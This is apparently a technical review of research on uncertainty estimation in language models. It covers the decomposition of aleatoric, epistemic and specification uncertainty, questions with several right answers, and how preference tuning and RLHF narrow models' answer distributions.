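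The explanations that accompany a model's answers can show whether the answers differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the model sometimes named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. At other times it named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July. The facts in these replies are consistent, and only the interpretation of "in 1920" differs. For a question about a battery-powered torch, some replies treated the battery as a store of electrical energy and others as a store of chemical energy, which suggests a gap in knowledge. Without the explanations, the answers would have looked much the same in both cases.

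To check the diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified every question in the sample and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. If the diagnoses were correct, entropy should have fallen most for the questions that o1-mini had labeled ambiguous.

| Dataset and answering model | Ambiguous question | Both | Gap in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
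| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as expected in every row, so the diagnoses contain some information, but they do not separate the causes cleanly. Nan and colleagues write that clarification has little effect on gaps in knowledge, yet it removed between a quarter and a half of the entropy in those cases. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the two pure diagnoses differed by only four percentage points for GPT-3.5. Either o1-mini often misjudged the cause, or the clarified questions also contained hints that helped with the answer.

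Nan and colleagues acknowledge that their test is indirect, because no dataset records the true cause of a model's uncertainty. They chose not to use AmbigQA's labels, which they consider subjective, since a question that is ambiguous to an annotator may not be ambiguous to the model. This objection also applies to the AUROC figures for the clarification methods.

Their approach also names the missing knowledge. On difficult physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, o1-mini identified the concept behind the disagreement, and a web search supplied a short passage about it. With this passage, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72% on the physics questions where it had been uncertain. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%. The baseline was the question alone, so a passage found by searching for the question itself might have helped as much.

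Extra information could not fix every error. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 of the uncertain questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong when given the passage, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. These errors are epistemic in the sense used here, because a better model would avoid them, but the user can't fix them by supplying a fact.

### Separating three sources of uncertainty

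Hou and colleagues' method varies the question and holds the model fixed, whereas a deep ensemble does the opposite. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, vary both and obtain three terms. Several models answer every clarified version of a question, and the entropy of all the answers together is the sum of

- residual aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of one model's answers to one version;
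- specification uncertainty, the disagreement between versions within each model, averaged over the models;
- epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between models after each has averaged its answers over the versions.

Suppose two models with equal weights answer the president question for France and for Brazil. They agree on France's president but name different presidents for Brazil, and each model always gives the same answer for a given country. Together, they give the French president a probability of 0.5 and the two Brazilian names 0.25 each, so total uncertainty is 1.5 bits. Each model alone gives two answers equally often, so specification uncertainty is 1 bit. The remaining 0.5 bits are epistemic, and the residual term is zero. Input clarification ensembling with either model alone would give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although at least one of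 the models is wrong about Brazil.

Vashurin and colleagues also argue that Hou and colleagues are wrong to label the average-entropy term epistemic. A perfect predictor would know how likely each reading is and how likely each answer is under it. If the outcome is still random once the reading is clear, as with the fair coin, this predictor's average-entropy term is above zero even though it has nothing left to learn. The label is correct only when the reading determines the answer. Walha and colleagues use the same labels, so the objection applies to them too.

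Hou and colleagues could reply that a single model has no other term in which missing knowledge could appear. Vashurin and colleagues consider this defence and answer that a single model can't express its epistemic uncertainty in this way but may still have some. They also show why every method needs assumptions about a question's possible readings. Examples of questions and answers show how often each answer is right, but the same frequencies can arise from one clear reading with a random outcome or from several readings that each fix the answer. The readings therefore have to come from another source, which in practice is another language model.

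In the experiments on text, the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input. Three ensembles gave the answers, two made up of fine-tuned checkpoints of a small Gemma model and one combining four models from different developers. On 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, specification uncertainty detected the ambiguous ones with AUROCs of 0.658, 0.668 and 0.602. Without clarifications, total uncertainty was no better than guessing, at 0.487 to 0.502, and disagreement between models reached 0.544 at most. This larger test confirms that clarifications add information, but also that using a newer model to write them is not enough to make the ambiguities in AmbigQA easy to find.

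A second test used passages from which the researchers had deleted the information needed to answer a question. Specification uncertainty distinguished these passages from the originals with an AUROC of 0.771 to 0.787. Here, though, total uncertainty without clarifications did nearly as well, at 0.734 to 0.780. Deleting the needed information makes a model less certain, which any measure of spread can detect, whereas a model can answer an ambiguous question with complete confidence.

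On AmbigQA's 830 clear questions, the residual term was the best of the three terms at finding wrong answers for both Gemma ensembles, with AUROCs of 0.810 and 0.774, compared with 0.683 and 0.680 for the epistemic term. For the mixed ensemble, the residual and specification terms were about equal, at 0.720 and 0.723, and the epistemic term reached only 0.543. Total uncertainty without any clarifications did better than all three terms, at 0.844 and 0.836 for the Gemma ensembles and 0.769 for the mixed one, so clarifying a question that is already clear seems to make errors slightly harder to find.

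The new labels also have a problem. If a clear factual question has one right answer, a perfectly informed model would have no uncertainty about it, so the residual term must measure missing knowledge, which is how Hou and colleagues interpret it. Disagreement between models captured less of this missing knowledge, much as Balabanov and Linander's adapters spread their probabilities in the same way on questions they got wrong. "Residual aleatoric" fits the uncertainty about the coin, and perhaps about questions with several right answers, but "epistemic" still better describes the uncertainty about the birthday question.

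## Does the split hold when a question has several right answers?

The question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" is unambiguous but has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. It needs no clarification, unlike a question that refers to "this country" without saying which one. Even a perfectly informed model could give any of the three answers, so the uncertainty is aleatoric.

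In a medical example from Tomov and colleagues, the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one right answer, insulin, but the question of which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. Questions with several right answers aren't always easy to tell from underspecified ones. Here, details about the patient could rule out some of the medicines, so the fire question is a clearer example.

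*MAQA* (2024) introduced a dataset of questions with several right answers, and models had to list all the answers. Common uncertainty scores were much worse at detecting errors on these questions than on questions with one answer. The drop was smaller on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, probably because most of those still ask for a single answer.

### Why entropy works with one right answer

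Tomov and colleagues begin with questions that have only one right answer, y*. The true distribution p* then gives y* a probability of 1, so epistemic uncertainty, KL(p*‖p), reduces to −ln p(y*). It depends only on the probability the model gives y*.

High entropy limits how much probability a model can put on any one answer, including the right one. Suppose a model chooses among three dates for Kalai's birthday and has an entropy of 1.04 nats. It can put at most 50% on any one date, so its divergence from the truth is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever date is right. This lower bound weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With 365 dates, a model with the same entropy could put 88% on the right one, and the bound falls to 0.12 nats.

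Low entropy comes with no such guarantee, because a model can be confident of a wrong date. But a model that is accurate on average can't make this mistake often. If its entropy is at most 0.098 nats, one answer has at least 98% of the probability. The divergence is then at most 0.02 nats if that answer is right, and at least 3.91 nats if it is wrong. Suppose that the divergence averages 0.2 nats over all questions, and that half of the model's predictions have entropy this low. If more than about 10% of those confident predictions were wrong, they alone would push the average above 0.2. In general,

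share of low-entropy predictions that are right ≥ 1 − L / [−r ln(1 − γ)],

where L is the average divergence, r is the share of predictions with low entropy, and γ is the smallest probability that the top answer can have at that entropy.

The argument extends to ensembles because the disagreement term can't exceed total uncertainty. High disagreement therefore means the averaged prediction has high entropy, and hence high divergence. Low disagreement is reassuring only if the members are accurate on average, since inaccurate models can also agree.

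### Why it fails with several

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of p and answer B a probability of 1 − p, where p is at most 0.5. If both answers are right and p* has the same two probabilities, the divergence is zero. If only A is right, the divergence is −ln p, which is at least 0.69 nats. Any score computed from the model's probabilities is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the model is exactly right or badly wrong. With K possible answers, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/K, so if only that answer is right, the divergence is at least ln K.

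The table shows how entropy relates to the divergence for two such models, with values in nats.

| Probabilities of A and B | Entropy | Divergence if only A is right | Divergence if A and B are equally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

If only answer A is right, the model with higher entropy is further from the truth, but if A and B are equally right, the model with lower entropy is further from it. Someone who knew which case applied could use entropy to tell which model was further from the truth. Tomov and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to not knowing how much aleatoric uncertainty a question has.

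Comparing several models doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". Their disagreement is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three models. But if the three answers are equally right, the average of their predictions matches the true distribution p* exactly, so its divergence from p* is zero. The same can happen with any ensemble whose members differ, because p* could equal their average. Conversely, three models that always answer "heat" have zero disagreement, although their average misses two of the right answers.

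The second section showed that the disagreement term equals the expected divergence of the average if one of the members matches the truth. Here none of them does, so this case does not contradict that result.

### A test with estimated answer frequencies

To test scores on such questions, Tomov and colleagues had to estimate p*. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA and had GPT-4.1 mini reword them to ask for exactly one answer, as in "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?". They then searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the estimated probabilities are about 35%, 36% and 28%.

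They dropped questions for which at least one right answer had no passages. This left 468 questions in the first dataset, MAQA*, and 2,553 in the second, AmbigQA*. The average aleatoric uncertainty is 1.11 nats in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, treating each question as having one right answer.

Tomov and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the divergence from p*. They computed the ensemble's disagreement term over all three models. They rated each score by the probability that it ranks two questions in the same order as their divergences do. This measure has the same scale as AUROC.

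The table shows the results for the base models, with the range over the three models where they differ.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer text | 0.74–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.60–0.66 |
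| Small neural network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.73 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The score for disagreement falls from 0.85 on questions with a single right answer to almost exactly the level of guessing on MAQA*. An ensemble of the three instruct models gives similar results, with 0.87 on single-answer questions, 0.50 on MAQA* and 0.60 on AmbigQA*. Scores are somewhat higher on AmbigQA* because many of its questions have one dominant answer and so resemble single-answer questions. All the uncertainty measures become less accurate as H(p*) rises, and on the most open questions many of them rank the questions in roughly the reverse order, as in the last column of the earlier table.

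The networks in the last row had an advantage, because Tomov and colleagues trained them to predict the divergence itself. They still did poorly, which suggests that the models' internal activations don't clearly encode it either. This evidence is weaker for MAQA*, where each network had only about 310 training questions.

From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on the single-answer questions in TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on the multiple-answer questions in MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often don't know any of the right answers and guess widely, so high entropy still indicates ignorance. Larger models know more of the answers, so their entropy increasingly reflects the question rather than what they don't know.

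### Is text frequency a fair standard?

The results depend on whether Wikipedia counts are a reasonable p*. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited training data would reproduce the distribution of its training text, so the text is the right reference for what the model could still learn. They also found that the models were closer to p* on questions whose answers had more passages. Replacing Wikipedia with either of two large collections of training text changed the scores for semantic entropy by at most 0.06.

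These checks show that the counts are stable, but not that a good answerer should follow them. Wikipedia may mention fuel slightly more often than oxygen in connection with fire, but that doesn't mean people asked for one component should say "fuel" more often. The distinction matters even more for the diabetes question, since a medicine that people write about often is not necessarily a better choice. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

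A model can also have a high divergence from p* without ever giving a wrong answer. Suppose a model always answers "heat", one of the three right answers. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to right answers that a model never gave, so this model's divergence would be about 1.9 nats. A second model gives each right answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer, "carbon dioxide", the other 40%, but its divergence is only 0.52 nats. A user who needs one right answer would prefer the first model.

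The test therefore shows that the scores don't measure how well a model reproduces the frequencies of right answers. It doesn't show how well they would detect wrong answers. The theoretical problem also applies to detecting wrong answers, because a model that chooses evenly among three right answers has the same entropy as one that chooses evenly among three wrong ones.

### Which error should disagreement predict?

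A second question is whether the disagreement term should predict the divergence of the averaged prediction or of each member. Tomov and colleagues apparently used the averaged prediction, since they list the same disagreement score for all three models. This fits their theory, but the average can be right when every member is wrong. In the counterexample, where each model knows only one component of the fire triangle, each has a divergence of about 2 nats under the 0.01 rule, while their average has none.

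In this example, the high disagreement correctly indicates that each member is missing something. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues would count this as visible uncertainty, because combining the members removes it. The test measures how well disagreement predicts invisible uncertainty, which remains after the members are combined. A score of 0.51 is therefore a poor result for someone who uses the averaged prediction, but it doesn't show how well disagreement would predict a single member's errors.

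A user usually gets one answer from one model. For the fire question, any of the three models would give a right answer, so neither the members' divergence nor the average's would matter. Disagreement would matter if the user wanted all the right answers, because it shows that no single model lists them all.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and others proposed iterative prompting for questions with several right answers. The model answers the question, then answers it again with its first answer in the prompt. In Tomov and colleagues' version, the added sentence begins "A possible answer to the question". Reading that heat is a possible answer should not make a model that has learned the fire triangle any more or less likely to answer "fuel", but a model that is guessing at Kalai's birthday may copy the date it has just read.

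The method measures this dependence by the mutual information between the first and second answers. Let q(y₁, y₂) be the model's probability of answering y₁ and then y₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be its distributions for each answer separately. If right answers are independent draws from p*, the true probability of the pair is p*(y₁)p*(y₂). The divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs then splits into three parts:

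KL(q‖p*×p*) = I(y₁; y₂) + KL(q₁‖p*) + KL(q₂‖p*).

The first part, I, is the mutual information. The other two parts can't be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on the divergence, and we can calculate it without knowing p*. Suppose a model guesses equally between two dates, then repeats whichever one is put in the prompt 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats. If the model ignored the date in the prompt, the mutual information would be zero.

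The impossibility proof doesn't apply here, because the method uses the model's answers to a second prompt as well as its original distribution. The method needs no extra data, but it assumes that models copy suggestions only when their epistemic uncertainty is high. A model that copies every suggestion would get a high score even if its first answers followed p* exactly. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong date would repeat that date despite the suggestion and get a score near zero. This is consistent with the bound, because the true divergence can be much larger than a lower bound on it.

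Tomov and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. In their test, iterative prompting did about as well as semantic entropy, with scores of 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA*. They limited the method to ten samples per question and tested it against the divergence for a single answer, although the bound concerns pairs of answers. Even so, the scores give little reason to think that iterative prompting separates the two kinds of uncertainty on these questions.

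### Learning from two answers per question

Johnson and colleagues change the training data instead. If the data contain one flip of each coin, a model that can't tell the coins apart can't learn whether all of them are fair or half always land on heads and the other half always land on tails. Two flips per coin distinguish these cases, because fair coins give one head and one tail half the time and coins that always land the same way never do.

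Johnson and colleagues therefore train a model on two independent answers to each question and let it read the first while predicting the second. If the model already knows how the answers are distributed, reading one of them doesn't help. If it doesn't know, the first answer is useful evidence. They compare this with a student who looks at someone else's answer, and measure how much the model "cheats" with the quantity

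V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)],

where p(y | y) is the probability of y after the model has read y as the first answer. For fair coins, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or zero. Now suppose that half of the coins land on heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. After one head, the chance of another is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. This is the same variance between members that an ensemble with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 had in the second section.

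If the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, V provably equals the average squared difference between p(y) and p*(y) over the questions the model can't distinguish. Unlike the corresponding result for ensembles, this does not require the truth to be among the models considered.

One test of the method used small images, each labelled by more than 50 people, and took the spread of the labels as p*. The best pair model predicted a squared error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks predicted 0.014 from the variance of its members, but its actual error was 0.053. In a harder version with scrambled images and extra labels, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 while its prediction stayed at 0.014. The pair model's prediction rose to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150.

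In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on questions with several right answers. For requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", the training answers were varied true statements, including "That's an even number" and the spelling of the digit. They measured the model's confidence in a statement by the ratio p(y)/p(y | y), which is 1 if seeing the statement first does not make the model more likely to give it. For digit 2506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.09 for a statement that spelled out "seven". These ratios are close to the probabilities that the statements are true of a random digit, one half and one tenth.

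Over the first 3,000 digits, filtering statements by this ratio left fewer false ones than filtering by their probability or by how often the model repeated the same meaning. The ratio occasionally exceeded 1, which cannot happen if the model is calibrated, and it reached 10,000 or more for some malformed statements. The model had only 19 million parameters and was trained from scratch on an artificial task, so it is unclear whether a large language model's predictions about pairs would be accurate enough for this method.

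### Learning from more answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two answers per question to any number, k. Its example is a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. As with the coins, the scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't. Telling these cases apart requires a second doctor's independent opinion on each scan.

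The model used by Ahdritz and colleagues predicts a mixture, a weighted set of answer distributions like the one an ensemble produces. The mixture is higher-order calibrated if it matches the actual mix of true distributions among all inputs that get the same prediction. The researchers prove that the average-entropy term then equals the average aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and that the disagreement term equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the mean. This justifies calling the two terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without assumptions about the true distributions or the family of models. Developers can also check an existing ensemble for higher-order calibration if they have enough answers per question.

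The guarantee covers groups of inputs rather than each input separately. If the model can't distinguish two scans, calibration can't show which one is ambiguous.

With k answers per question, we can only estimate each true distribution. For questions with two possible answers, this adds an error of at most 1/√k, or 0.1 with 100 answers per question, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. Some versions of the split need much less data, and two answers per question are enough if we measure spread by variance instead of entropy.

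The method does not require retraining. Developers can group the questions for which a model gives the same prediction, sample questions from each group, collect k answers to each one, and use the observed frequencies as the mixture. With two possible answers and k = 2, about 1,000 questions per group are enough to estimate the mixture of observed frequencies to within 0.1, with 95% certainty. With ten possible answers and k = 10, the same formula gives almost 13 million questions per group. Fewer may be enough, but free text has far more than ten possible answers, and Ahdritz and colleagues' experiments used only image classification.

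Both approaches avoid the impossibility result because the model learns and reports more than a single answer distribution. However, they require several independent answers to the same question, which are not always available. Several people can each name a component of the fire triangle, but, as Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome happens only once. The answers must also come from p*. If the people who supply them share a misconception, the model will learn it as one of the right answers. Tomov and colleagues nevertheless cite both approaches as examples of the kind of training they hope to see more of.

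### Splitting uncertainty into more parts

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) instead replace the two-way split with three parts: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which comes from picking tokens at random. They measure each part by varying one thing and computing the semantic entropy of the answers. They use five paraphrases of the question for input ambiguity, five adapters trained with different random seeds for knowledge gaps, and five samples from the same model for decoding randomness. They acknowledge that the parts overlap and don't add up to a total.

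The table shows the AUROC of each part for detecting wrong answers.

| Task and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is no better than guessing, even though it is meant to reflect gaps in knowledge. The adapters were probably too similar to disagree much, like those Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured. The GSM8K results are hard to interpret because Taparia and colleagues count an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with the reference answer, which is a poor test for mathematics.

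The labels "input ambiguity" and "decoding randomness" are also doubtful. In one example from Taparia and colleagues, the model was asked which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993, and its answers changed with the paraphrase. The question has one reading and one right answer, so the changes indicate missing knowledge. Taparia and colleagues recommend asking the user to clarify when input ambiguity is high, which would not help here. For the fire question, a model that knew all three components would score high on decoding randomness. They recommend adjusting how the software samples tokens in that case, which would make the answers more uniform but no more correct.

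Yang, Hao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models*, offer a more general split whose parts add up to the total uncertainty. It works with any list of factors that might affect an answer, such as the wording of the prompt or the examples in it. The first part is the mutual information between the answer and the first factor. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the second factor once the first is known, and so on through the list. The last part is the average entropy of the answers when all the factors are fixed. Hou and colleagues' method is the special case in which the only factor is the clarification.

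The size of each part can depend on the order of the factors. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model compares two objects in a picture. The prompt can name the objects by color or by shape, and it can have either of two phrasings. Suppose the model answers "left" when the prompt uses color with the first phrasing or shape with the second, and "right" otherwise. If all four prompts are equally common, knowing only one factor doesn't help to predict the answer, but knowing both determines it. All of the uncertainty, which is one bit, then goes to whichever factor comes second. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the order according to how the factors depend on one another, but that doesn't help here because the factors are independent.

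A longer list of factors can help with fixing prompts by showing what makes a model change its answer. But with every factor fixed, it doesn't show whether the remaining variation comes from several right answers or from guessing.

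## What does preference tuning do to a model's answer distribution?

All the methods described so far rely on how widely a model's answers spread, which depends on its training as well as on what it knows. Pretraining teaches a model to match the distribution of text, and preference tuning then rewards it for giving answers that people prefer. Preference tuning often concentrates probability on fewer answers, an effect called sharpening.

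### From matching text to earning reward

Pretraining minimizes a model's cross-entropy on real text, which is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the text. Suppose a model has to answer A or B to a group of questions it can't tell apart, and A is right for 60% of them. Its loss is lowest if it gives A a probability of 60%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this also tends to make base models calibrated over the meanings of whole answers. If a model gives its most likely meaning a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering that probability whenever it is this confident. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment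 is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model that gives each answer a score, r. The usual assumption is that the share of raters who prefer A to B is

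exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)].

The developers then train the language model to maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p_ref),

where p_ref is the model's distribution before this step. The KL penalty keeps the model close to p_ref, and β sets its strength. DPO learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum.

Without the penalty, the model would earn most by always giving the answer with the highest reward. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, this is true even if only 51% of raters prefer that answer. With the penalty, the optimum is

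p_opt(y) = p_ref(y) exp[r(y)/β] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check this by rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β KL(p‖p_opt). Only the divergence depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p_opt.

With two answers, tuning therefore multiplies the odds of A by exp[(r(A) − r(B))/β]. The table shows the optimum when the model starts with 50% on each answer and A's reward is only 0.1 higher than B's, so 52.5% of raters prefer A.

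| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Entropy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

At β = 1, the tuned model in the table gives A as often as raters prefer it. In practice, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They show that if a share s of raters prefers an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to

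p_ref(y) × s^(1/β).

This follows because the reward is ln s plus a constant. With the usual values of β, tuning therefore raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 4¹⁰ to 1 at β = 0.1. A model that started with equal probabilities would then give A 99.9999% of the time. Tuning at this β changes the raters' shares in the same way as sampling from them at a temperature of 0.1.

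Preference tuning can hide correct answers as well as minority opinions. Suppose a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle, and raters slightly favor "fuel", with shares of 36% for fuel, 34% for heat and 30% for oxygen. If the model starts with equal probabilities for the three answers, the optimal probabilities after tuning at β = 0.1 are 58%, 33% and 9%. At β = 0.01, fuel gets 99.7%, although all three answers are correct.

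If raters have no preference between answers, the optimum keeps the answers' proportions in p_ref, the starting model's distribution. For example, if raters are evenly split but the starting model answers A 80% of the time, the tuned model will too. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that a perfect reward model therefore wouldn't remove the starting model's bias.

Some sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in a widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. When it is noise, favoring the majority works like taking a vote, and on factual questions that raters can check, it moves probability to the right answer. The formula describes an optimum that training may not reach, so only measurements can show how much the answer distributions of real models narrow.

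### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

Tuning can reduce the number of ways in which a model words an answer or the number of different answers it gives. Since the wording determines the meaning, the entropy of the full text splits exactly into two parts:

entropy over texts = entropy over meanings + average entropy over wordings of the same meaning.

Suppose a base model gives two dates for Kalai's birthday equally often and words each date in four equally likely ways. The entropy over its eight texts is 3 bits, with 1 bit from the date (the semantic entropy) and 2 bits from the wording. If tuning leaves only one wording for each date, the total falls to 1 bit, but semantic entropy doesn't change. If tuning instead leaves one date in four wordings, the total falls only to 2 bits, but semantic entropy falls to zero.

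That drop is a problem if the remaining date is wrong, because the model's confidence then exceeds its accuracy. If the date is right, tuning has removed an error. Losing variety of meaning affects semantic entropy, as does confidence that exceeds accuracy, but losing only variety of wording does not.

### How many different answers remain

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how much models' answers varied on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each model answered each of 200 questions ten times at temperature 1. The table shows how many of the ten answers counted as different on average, and how often all ten fell into a single group.

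| Model | Average number of groups | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 7.27 | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| The same after SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| The same after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| The same after SFT with the Tulu 3 recipe | 9.02 | 0.0% |
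| The same after the full Tulu 3 recipe | 9.31 | 0.5% |

The difference between the two Qwen models is too large to be due to chance, but it reflects all the training after pretraining, not just preference tuning. Liu attributes the narrowing mainly to DPO, based on the Zephyr results. That evidence is thin, because the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions, and SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 groups per question. Preference tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's answers. The Tulu 3 recipe follows DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, and its final model did not differ significantly from its base.

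Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its rates depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. The main method groups two answers together if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of neighboring characters. By this rule, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" count as the same answer. Of the full 790 questions, 40% had a single group of answers by this method, and 79% did when similarity was measured with a sentence encoder. With entailment models, which tend to separate answers with different details, only 6–9% of the 200 questions had a single group, compared with 28.5% by shared characters.

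The rate also depends on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the rate from 32% to 8%. Part of this drop comes from the method, because longer answers share fewer character pairs even when their main point is the same. The comparison between base and instruct models is more informative than any single rate.

### What happens at the level of tokens

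Liu also measured the entropy of each next-token prediction for the Zephyr models. It averaged 1.175 nats for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so the final model kept 66% of the original entropy. Liu concludes that DPO removes the variety between answers while leaving much of the uncertainty about individual tokens. But in the same models, the entropy over groups of answers fell only from 2.17 to 1.90 nats, so the final model kept 87% of it. The comparison is rough, because ten answers can have an entropy of at most 2.30 nats and the base model was close to this limit. Ten answers may therefore not show how much variety training removed.

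*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) expresses token entropy as a branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token. It is calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. On this scale, Liu's three values are about 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2. Across a range of tasks, base models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families had branching factors roughly two to five times those of their instruct versions. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2.

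In story writing, which training stage narrows a model's output most depends on the model's size and training recipe. In one series of models, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then reduced it to 2.17. For OLMo 2, SFT had the larger effect at 7 billion parameters (a drop of 42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO had the larger effect at 13 billion (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT). These results don't support blaming DPO in general for the narrowing.

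A few opening words may account for much of tuning's effect. Yang, Li and Holtzman let a base model write most of an answer, but had a smaller instruct model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. The branching factor fell after these words, most of which came early in the answer. This suggests that tuning partly steers the model towards predictable styles of answer it learned in pretraining. If so, a large drop in token entropy could reflect a settled style more than greater certainty about the facts.

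### Reasoning models

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning, often with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check instead of answers that people prefer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training. "Think" was trained on the written reasoning of two other models, "Instruct" was trained on broader data, and "RL-Zero" went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart a sentence encoder placed them, leaving out the reasoning.

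The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

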